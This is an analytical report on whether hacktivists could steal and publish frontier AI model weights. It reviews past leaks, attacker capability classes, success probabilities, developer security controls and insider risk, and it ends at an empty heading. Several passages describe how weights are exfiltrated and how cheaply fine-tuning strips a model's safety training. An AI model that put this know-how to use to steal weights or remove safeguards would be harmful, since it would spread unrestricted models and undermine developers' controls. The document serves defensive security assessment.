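Many companies already do most of what the first two levels require, so reaching them takes little extra effort. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which they cannot do if the rules stop them from learning what colleagues have found. Secure buildings and staff vetting can also take years to arrange, while some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers the same thing.

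The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary against powerful states and very costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. A company worried mainly about hacktivists would not have to settle that question, because protection at level 2 or 3 should stop most groups like the ones that broke into HBGary Federal and Stratfor. However, a single researcher who sympathized with such a group could still describe a method to it from memory.

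It is less obvious why a hacktivist would publish such training methods. A copy of the weights is ready to run, but a training method is useful only to those with the computing power, data and staff to apply it. Publication would mainly benefit rival companies and governments, so a hacktivist who opposed the AI industry would be helping it advance, and one who wanted ordinary people to have the technology would do little for them.

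Techniques for improving a finished model are an important exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these are relatively cheap to apply, so a small team could use stolen ones on a model that is already free to download. Publishing a few such techniques might give a group that wanted wider access to AI part of what it hoped to gain from stealing weights.

### Whether documents suit a hacktivist better than weights

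The Columbia theft suggested that internal documents are more useful than weights to a hacktivist who wants to hurt an AI company's reputation, because anyone can read an email but a terabyte of weights is too large to run well on an ordinary computer.

Stolen documents can also be useful even if the theft is interrupted. Part of an email archive can reveal a scandal, whereas a model will not run from an incomplete weights file. An intruder who expects to be caught at any moment therefore has good reason to take email first. Phineas Fisher took Hacking Team's email first for this reason.

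The case for stealing documents is weaker when the company has done nothing scandalous or has kept any scandal out of writing. The hackers who breached HBGary Federal found a scandal only by luck, and a typical large leak contains little news. AI companies' own employees can also reveal embarrassing information without a hack. Two people familiar with the OpenAI breach told *The New York Times* about it. A company can also recover from embarrassment, as HBGary, Inc. did.

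Publishing weights would do the developer more lasting harm than publishing internal messages, and only stolen weights would give the public the model itself. A group that wants to release a model would have little use for an email archive except to get further into the company's systems. But most hacktivists in the earlier cases wanted to expose, embarrass or punish their targets. If such a group attacks a leading AI company, it is much more likely to obtain messages than a model, and it may be satisfied with them.

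The theft of internal messages can still put an AI company's weights at risk, because the messages can reveal who has access to a model, which suppliers the company uses and how it names its systems. Even a detail as minor as the format of a web address helped the Discord group find Mythos.

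## Model weights leaked to the public, and the motives for publishing them

No known intruder at an AI company has put a leading developer's private model online. But restricted weights have reached the public at least three times, from NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Only the NovelAI leak is known to have started with a break-in. Meta and Mistral had both given copies to people outside the company, and in each case somebody passed one on.

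### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is a subscription service from the American company Anlatan that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022, days after launching a model for drawing anime characters, Anlatan announced that an intruder had breached its code repositories. The model's weights soon spread through BitTorrent.

Anlatan tried to slow the spread with copyright law. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, reproduces a complaint that Anlatan apparently sent to Google on 12 November 2022, about five weeks after the breach. The complaint objected to the distribution of leaked "checkpoint" files, saved copies of a model's weights. Other users dismissed the poster as a spammer with no connection to Anlatan. They may have been right, but the post linked to two entries in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, so anyone could check whether the complaint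 was real.

By then a takedown could achieve little. NovelAI had made its model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, or training it further on new pictures. Hobbyists then fine-tuned the leaked model and merged its weights with those of other models. Many of the anime models shared later seem to descend from it. After several rounds of merging, it is hard to prove where a set of weights came from, and people using it may not know that part of it was stolen.

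### Meta's LLaMA

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the link spread quickly and that LLaMA became the most powerful language model the public could download. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

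Meta did not name the leaker or report an intrusion, saying only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Most likely, an approved researcher or somebody posing as one shared the files. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook itself rather than from the torrent.

Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's own GitHub page. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes this as mocking the application process. Meta defended its release policy while filing copyright complaints. One user's copy on GitHub went offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. These measures could not remove the copies people were already sharing, and 4chan users claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

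After the leak, a team at Stanford University built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that this was "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious person who wanted it. He was right about the bad actors but exaggerated how closed the model was, since anyone willing to ignore the licence could download it.

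### Mistral's "Miqu"

On about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. The Decoder reports that in users' first tests it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

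Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was the company's. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each number less precisely so it could run on weaker computers. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may have helped Mistral trace the leak. Another user soon converted the files into an unquantised version, which is easier to fine-tune.

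Mensch apparently did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. He commented that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had newer models to sell and a reputation for openness to protect. A company whose income depended on the leaked model would probably have gone to court.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are poor evidence that hacktivists could steal weights, because nobody had to defeat any security. They show how quickly a file spreads after one trusted person shares it. A developer that lets customers send requests to its model, but never gives them the file, avoids the risk of a customer leaking it, though its own staff and the companies that host its models may still be able to reach the weights.

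### Whether anyone has stolen weights since

Bengio and colleagues wrote that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI breach. The explanation may be that their report covers general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks from the most capable models, whereas NovelAI's model was a specialised version of a free image generator. It is safest to read the statement as applying to frontier models.

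The Fireworks breaches are the most important later case. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's notice, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. If they copied the weights, this was a theft that the victim has largely confirmed, but nobody has reported that the weights appeared online.

A month earlier, someone had offered Mistral's code for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the material looked a lot like code from a leak in May. That dispute was about code, and by early December 2026 no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

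### What publication would change

A developer cannot recall or patch published weights, or monitor what people do with them (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Users can switch off any external filter and train away the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Removing that tendency is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about 100 examples. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. Zhan and colleagues removed the safeguards of a closed model through its developer's customisation service, so keeping weights private is not a complete defence. But a developer can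 restrict such a service, whereas it has no control over a downloaded file. The cost would be higher for today's largest models, which are much larger than those used in these experiments.

Many people would be willing to remove the safeguards from a leaked model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Many are probably near-duplicates or too weak to do much harm. Still, a published frontier model would immediately have thousands of users who know how to modify it.

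Running it would be harder. The LLaMA models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model needed about 130 gigabytes of memory. The smallest needed about 14 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer could manage with some compression. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is 46 times as many as the largest LLaMA model.

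Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model would take up 1.5 terabytes and fill the memory of 19 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Kimi's predecessor was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. This reduces calculation, but a fast system still has to keep all the parameters in memory. Leading American companies do not generally publish how large their models are, so Kimi is only a guide to their size.

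Hobbyists could use LLaMA within days, but most people who downloaded a stolen frontier model would be unable to run it at a useful speed. Companies, governments and well-funded criminals could buy or rent the hardware to run one. Everyone else would need somebody to host the model, and a reputable cloud company would probably stop hosting it after a complaint like the one Meta sent to GitHub. Smaller hosts in countries that ignore such complaints might continue.

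### Why a hacktivist might publish a model

None of the people behind the three leaks is known to have published a political manifesto. Mensch attributed the Mistral leak to enthusiasm, and the joke on LLaMA's GitHub page suggests that at least one person enjoyed annoying Meta. As with HBGary Federal's emails, the political arguments came mainly from people who got the files later.

One of those arguments is that everyone should have access to knowledge. Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and activist, made the best-known case for breaking rules to provide it in his 2008 *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*. He urged people with access to academic papers to copy and share them with people who had none. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion about whether Hugging Face should remove the Mistral model, one user similarly defended the leak as "open access to knowledge" and "the democratization of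 ai". Others promised to re-upload the files if the site deleted them.

Publishing a frontier model would only partly serve this aim. A free copy of a paper helps anyone who can read it, but few people could run the model. The weights also reveal little about how the developer built it, so a student would learn much more from the training methods and data. Researchers would gain the most because they could examine the model's internal workings without asking permission, though many universities would forbid their staff to use stolen files.

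A leak could also make companies less willing to share. The user who reported the Mistral model warned that leaving it online would set "a dangerous precedent" and discourage organisations from contributing to Hugging Face. Another user replied that Llama 2, which Meta released for download in July 2023, would not exist without the LLaMA leak. This is possible, but Meta may have been moving toward wider access anyway. CyberScoop notes that Meta had described the original LLaMA as "further democratizing access" before the leak.

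A second motive is to break a company's hold on a powerful technology. The same defender of the Mistral leak called keeping the model online "a digital middle finger" to the idea that such technology belongs in a "corporate vault". This motive is the closest to traditional hacktivism, and publishing the weights would advance it more than it would advance open access. The company would permanently lose exclusive control, and rivals could study the model or sell access to it in places where the company could not easily sue. They could also disguise the model's origin by fine-tuning it or merging it with others, as probably happened with NovelAI's model.

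Even so, the developer would keep its staff, data centres and customers. Most businesses would rather pay for a legal service with support than depend on a stolen file, and the developer would soon have a newer model to sell. Power might also move to other large organisations rather than to the public, because those organisations own the machines needed to run the model. A hacktivist who dislikes concentrated power might therefore think the leak had achieved little.

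Somebody might instead leak a model's weights to expose what it can do, for example to prove that it is more dangerous than its developer admits. This motive is conjecture, because no known group has called for stealing weights for this reason. The aim would be reasonable, because outsiders with the weights could run tests that the developer had refused to allow. But anybody else with the weights could use the model's dangerous abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the LLaMA leak that each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on somebody discovering a dangerous feature. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this argument, but it is a fair objection to publishing a model to prove that it is dangerous.

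Hacktivists could often make their point with less risk by leaking files other than the weights. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, a hacker took source code from the AI music company Suno. The code reportedly described how the company had collected millions of songs for training. Suno confirmed a limited breach and said that most of the code was outdated. The model's weights would have been much weaker evidence, because nobody can simply read a list of training songs from them.

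Users attached to a retired model might want to save it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some people also organise to preserve models that are already public. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a private BitTorrent archive whose founders believe that open models should remain available after the sites that host them close. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when the archive has only one copy of it. At the end of November 2026, the archive listed 33 files totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models with their refusals removed.

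LibreAGI archives weights that their developers or other users have released, and all the original sources in its catalogue were still online on 1 December. Archiving released weights is very different from breaking into a company, and no known group has proposed stealing a retired model, so this motive is also conjecture. Publication would suit it unusually well, however, because the users want one particular model rather than a better one, and an older model may be cheaper to run. A few employees may share the users' attachment, so a developer should protect retired weights as carefully as current ones for as long as it keeps them.

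Publishing model weights looks self-defeating for a hacktivist who opposes AI itself. It would give more people a powerful model, help rival developers and take control away from the only company able to restrict the model's use. An opponent might hope that the scandal would frighten investors or force governments to regulate, but no known anti-AI group has argued for leaking weights on these grounds. The plan would also require the group to cause the harm it warns about. The group could embarrass the company more safely by proving that it had the weights without releasing them.

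A leaker with any of these motives faces the problem that people with other aims can reuse the material. Criminals adopted Hacking Team's leaked exploits within a day, whatever Phineas Fisher had intended. A hacktivist who published a model for students or researchers would have just as little control over who used it.

### How soon a free model would catch up

A hacktivist who wants the public to have a powerful model could also wait for open-weight models to catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

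| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the lead is usually measured in months.

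A careful theft could use up most of that time. The Hacking Team breach took Phineas Fisher roughly 65 days, including preparation. A hacktivist who started on the day Claude Fable 5.1 came out and worked at the same speed would have published it one day after Moonshot legally released a model with the same score for free. They would have risked years in prison to publish a model that scored no higher than one people could already download.

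The comparison leaves out some reasons a thief might want a closed model. An overall score can hide large differences in particular skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Somebody who wanted a model for hacking would therefore still have a reason to prefer a stolen one. Raschka also counted only publicly available models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An intruder with access to a developer's servers might find an unreleased model much further ahead.

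The short lead weakens the motive for theft most among people who want open access, because free models already give them most of what they would get from stealing one. It has less effect on someone who wants to humiliate a particular company, and hardly any on someone who misses a retired model. The lead stays short only if Moonshot and other developers keep publishing their best weights. If they stopped, or their governments made them stop, the lead would grow and so would the political appeal of a theft.

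## What stealing frontier model weights would take, and where hacktivist groups stand

A hacktivist group that wanted to publish a frontier model would still need the skill, time, money and access to steal it. The most detailed public estimate of what that takes is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) that introduced the five-class scale of attackers. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and searched for real cases of each attack method they considered.

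### RAND's five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes operations roughly as capable as its description or less capable.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure and no access to the target |
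| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |

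OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations. These involve about 100 people from several professions working for a year, with a budget of up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which involve about 1,000 people working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

For hacktivists the most important step is from OC2 to OC3, where the number of people rises tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. The class names are only examples, and an operation's class depends on which description it fits. Because the scale classifies operations rather than groups, one group can appear in different classes at different times. A skilled group's low-priority attack is in OC2, even if the group could do more with several months and a reason to persist.

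Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 operations, one at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL5, where Nevo and colleagues require only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops OC5 operations.

RAND (2024) describes SL2 as mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere, with all copies of the weights on a few monitored servers. SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already have unexpected access. It adds two independent layers of security, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 requires four independent layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

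### Where the earlier groups fall

RAND did not rate any of the hacktivist groups from the earlier cases. The placements below are estimates based on public evidence, and several depend on the groups' claims about themselves.

| Group | Resources | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoName057(16) and the wartime defacers | Many volunteers, little time each | OC1 | Floods and defacements, with no sustained intrusion |
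| Z-Pentest Alliance | Unknown | OC1 | It claimed control panels that were already open to the internet |
| HBGary Federal hackers | Up to seven people, two days, no money | OC1 to OC2 | An amateur's time and budget, but more people and better judgement |
| LulzSec | Six core members, weeks | OC2 | Capable, but it chose easy targets and left Sony with only samples |
| AntiSec at Stratfor | Several people, under three weeks | OC2 | Hammond reached full control in nine days |
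| Phineas Fisher at Hacking Team | Apparently one person, about nine weeks | OC2 | One person's resources, with at least one rarer skill |
| Network Battalion 65 | A small group, about a month, members' own money | OC2 | Large thefts from poorly defended organisations |
| Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow | The Partisans report 60 members and donations | OC2, possibly OC3 | OC3 fits only if they really spent a year inside Aeroflot |
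| GhostSec | Unknown number of members, criminal partners | OC1 to OC2 | No confirmed intrusion of its own |
| KillSec and FunkSec | Rented software, many victims | OC2 | Little time for each victim |
| Columbia hacker | Apparently one person, 39 days or more | OC2 | A sustained intrusion, but by an unknown way in |

Most of the documented thefts therefore belong in OC2. KillSec's victim count does not put it in a higher class, because a gang that attacks about 1,000 organisations cannot spend months on each. The Aeroflot attack is the only strong candidate for OC3, and the evidence for how long it lasted comes from the attackers themselves.

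The table probably makes hacktivists look more capable than they are, because many of their victims had weak defences. RAND's benchmark for SL1, the lowest level, already includes multi-factor authentication, good password practice and fairly regular software updates. HBGary Federal had not turned on multi-factor authentication for its email, and nobody at Hacking Team had the job of updating software. Both companies fell short of SL1 in at least one respect, so a successful attack on either is poor evidence that the same hackers could defeat SL2 or SL3. But the table leaves out any group that nobody has detected.

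### Why one scale is not enough

Phineas Fisher is the clearest example of an attacker who does not fit neatly into one class. The hacker had about the resources of OC2 but claimed to have broken into Hacking Team with a zero-day. Nevo and colleagues rate how feasible each method is for each class, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). They give finding and exploiting a single zero-day a 2 for OC2 and a 4 for OC3. If the claim is true, the hacker had a skill more typical of a ten-person team.

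A score of 2 still means a 20–40% chance of success, so some OC2 attackers should succeed, and those are the ones who become famous. How Phineas Fisher got in is also disputed. Italian court documents blamed an out-of-date firewall, and attacking a flaw that already has a fix scores 4 for OC2. If the documents are right, the break-in was something most lone hackers could manage rather than an exceptional feat.

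Other groups fit RAND's categories badly for different reasons. The Cyber Partisans report six times as many members as an OC3 operation, but there is no sign that they have $1 million to spend on one attack. Ukrainian volunteers had OC2 skills at best, but their government's approval gave them something close to the legal cover that RAND lists under OC4. The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview had an amateur's resources but also had a contractor's account. The account gave the group much less access than a senior researcher would have, which is RAND's example of an insider.

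Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the scheme to help developers judge who might misuse an open-weight model, but it also suits hacktivists. Under it, Phineas Fisher would count as skilled and patient, with little money and no organisation. The scheme omits safety from arrest, which probably helped the hackers who attacked Russia more than money did.

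Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that their scale simplifies. They suggest choosing the class that fits best and then adjusting for the differences. A single scale is practical for a company because it has to build one set of defences against all possible attackers.

### A worked example

The feasibility scores also give a rough estimate of how likely a theft is. Suppose an attacker has to trick an employee into giving up access, widen that access, and find a copy of the weights that is less protected than the main one. The table converts each step's score to a percentage and multiplies the percentages.

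| Step | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (80–100%) |
| Widening access | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (80–100%) |
| Finding a less protected copy | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) |
| All three steps | About 5–19% | About 26–60% |

At the low end for OC2, for example, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 is 0.048, or about 5%.

These results are only illustrative. The same calculation gives OC1, an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, about a 2–10% chance of stealing a frontier model, and even 2% is very hard to believe. The figures are high mainly because the scores assume an average technology company at SL1. A leading AI company should be much better protected, at least around its weights.

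The calculation also wrongly treats the steps as independent. An attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the same skill decided all three, the overall chance could be as high as that of the hardest step, which is 20–40% for OC2 and 40–60% for OC3. But an alarm during one step can also end the whole operation.

Multiplying the scores raises a further problem for OC3, because each score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that method. One score may fit a criminal gang and the next a disgruntled employee, so the product may describe an attacker who combines strengths that no real one has.

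The calculation also stops when the attacker finds the weights, so it leaves out copying a very large file elsewhere unnoticed, which may be the hardest part. But it also ignores the attacker's alternatives, which makes theft look harder than it is. Someone who fails to trick an employee can look for a password that a programmer has accidentally exposed, a method that scores 3 for OC2.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, which makes the scores somewhat more reliable for hacktivists. The comparison between classes is probably more useful than the percentages. In this example, an OC3 operation is three to five times as likely to succeed as an OC2 operation.

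### How repeated attempts change the odds

Each score is for a single operation, but a well-known AI company may face many. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If ten OC2 operations each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. At 19% each, it is 88%. Even if better defences cut the chance to 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

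Real attempts are not independent either. A feasibility score partly reflects whether the weakness exists at the target. If a company has no poorly protected copy of its weights, the tenth group to look for one will fail for the same reason as the first. If the third step in the example depended entirely on the company, the overall chance could not rise above 20–40%, however many OC2 groups tried.

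This gives a company a good reason to remove weaknesses completely when it can. If it only makes a weakness harder to exploit, one of many attackers may eventually be skilled or lucky enough to succeed. For example, once the company deletes a spare copy of the weights, no attacker can steal that copy. A company can also learn from failed attempts if it notices them.

### How Anthropic protects its weights

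In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists hacktivists among the attackers these safeguards must stop from stealing weights, along with criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some insiders. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new kinds of attack from zero-days. None of the hacktivist groups in the earlier cases is an obvious candidate for those ten.

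Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One is a two-person rule for access to the weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's permission, which expires automatically.

Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on its computers. This should block much of the ready-made malware that criminals sell and hacktivists borrow, such as Network Battalion 65's version of Conti's ransomware. It would do less against someone like Phineas Fisher, who used features of Hacking Team's own systems for much of that breach. Anthropic says this control and its monitoring software together stop "less sophisticated malware".

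The most experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. If Phineas Fisher really copied 290 gigabytes from Hacking Team in a day, the transfer averaged about 27 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, the hacker's 44-day stay would have yielded about 475 gigabytes, less than half of a one-terabyte model.

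In May 2025, Anthropic expected its limits on outbound data to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, although research has questioned how far a model's size alone can protect it. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had already forced it to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which makes unusual transfers easier to spot.

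These protections look strong enough to stop most of the groups in the table, but that judgment relies on Anthropic's own description of them. The company acknowledged that its first version would almost certainly be imperfect, and it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An administrator's bypass between two networks exposed Hacking Team's source code. Suppliers are another weak point. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, but a contractor still helped outsiders get access to Mythos's answers in April 2026.

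### What developers have promised since

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 security for a model that could either significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for any future models that could replace the rare experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

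Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument about states and competition, but it leaves the company's promise to the public weaker than its own recommendation. This gap matters less for hacktivists than for state hackers, because Anthropic designed ASL-3 with hacktivists in mind, whereas SL4 is meant to stop leading states.

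It is harder to tell how well other developers protect their weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for treating risks, a category that includes security against model theft, was 21%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall.

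Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, not their practices, so a low score doesn't prove poor security. A developer might protect its weights well but publish little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders then can't check. Many of the policies also use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, so it would be hard to establish that a company had broken a commitment.

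Two laws give these policies more force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. They are also asked to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, a category that covers most hacktivists.

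California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may also encourage companies to promise less in their frameworks.

### Help from an insider

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, even though a single employee has far less money and staff, because a company has to invest about as much to defend robustly against either. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 combines protections against both. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

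Recruiting an insider is much more feasible for OC3 than for OC2. Nevo and colleagues rate "bribes and cooperation" at 1 for OC2 (at most a 20% chance) and 4 for OC3 (60–80%). Extortion has the same scores. Money is the most likely reason. A researcher at a leading AI company may earn far more than OC2's $10,000 budget, while OC3's $1 million could tempt some people to risk prison. An OC3 team also has more time to find the right person and approach them without revealing itself.

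These scores may underestimate hacktivists, because an employee who agrees with a group's cause does not need a bribe. Several people in the earlier cases helped for reasons other than money. Former police officers guided the Cyber Partisans because they opposed the Belarusian government, and prosecutors alleged that a journalist gave LulzSec's predecessors his login because he wanted to join their chats. Mistral blamed its leak on a customer's enthusiastic employee. A group with no budget could get the same kind of help if its cause were popular among AI researchers.

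Insiders also seem to matter more for weights than for other data. ENISA attributed only 0.8% of intrusions to them, but in two of the three known public leaks of restricted weights (LLaMA and Mistral's model), somebody apparently passed on a copy that the developer had shared. Three leaks are too few for a reliable percentage, though they suggest that a defence designed mainly around outside hackers would miss an important route.

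However, a sympathetic employee is useful to hacktivists only with the right access, so a short access list reduces the risk considerably. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would knowingly help a hacktivist steal a model. This rate is invented and could be far too high or too low. If 500 people can reach the weights, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 39%. With 50 people, it falls to about 5%. If the theft required two of those 50 to help knowingly, the chance that at least two would is about 0.1%. That last figure assumes that the second person would refuse or report a suspicious request, but a busy colleague might simply approve it.

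Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insider risk, which comes from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on a person's permissions, not their skill. The excluded employees would be the most useful to a hacktivist.

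The ASL-3 standard does not cover the threat from these employees, so Anthropic did not have to show that its protections would stop them, although they still face the two-person rule and monitoring. In this respect ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

Anthropic explained the exclusion in its policy's record of changes. Its main concern about weapons was that many people might gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the public version's safeguards than through theft. It also reasoned that the small number of employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

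This reasoning applies better to spies than to hacktivists. A spy would keep the stolen model private, so a single theft would give one organisation access. A hacktivist would want to publish it, which could give a great many people a model with removable safeguards. Anthropic could reply that few of those people would have the hardware to run it, and that a handful of trusted employees are unlikely to include a hacktivist. Both points are fair and reduce the risk, but the risk from publication would still differ from that of a private theft.

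In its 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that developers be able to argue that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use these models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of concerning behaviour by employees.

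### Lapsus$ as a benchmark

Lapsus$ is the best-known example of young hackers who paid for inside help. The group, which included several teenagers, broke into companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and the login provider Okta in 2021 and 2022. Like hacktivist groups, it was loosely organised and liked publicity, but its members mainly wanted money, attention and amusement. It claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, about the reported size of Claude's weights.

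The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reviewed the attacks in 2023 and found that Lapsus$ relied largely on cheap, well-known techniques. The group bought stolen passwords, paid employees and contractors for access, and took over victims' phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message. The board reported payments of up to $20,000 a week for access to a phone company's systems. At that top rate, one week of access would cost twice the budget RAND allows for an entire OC2 operation.

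Lapsus$ therefore had more money than a typical OC2 attacker and probably less technical skill than Phineas Fisher. Its success suggests that attackers can use bribery without ten experienced professionals if they have some money and are willing to ask many people. Nevo and colleagues cite the group's theft of Microsoft's source code as evidence that even companies with large security budgets can suffer serious breaches.

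The board also found that companies resisted the group much better if they used login apps or physical tokens instead of text messages, or if they quickly noticed unusual account activity. Anthropic's security keys would make a stolen phone number much less useful. They would not stop an employee from selling access, but the access that Lapsus$ bought often belonged to support staff and contractors, who are numerous and easy to approach. A group that wanted a model's weights would have to identify one of a few people, approach them without being reported, and then get past the colleague who has to approve the request.

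## Whether AI hacking tools close the gap

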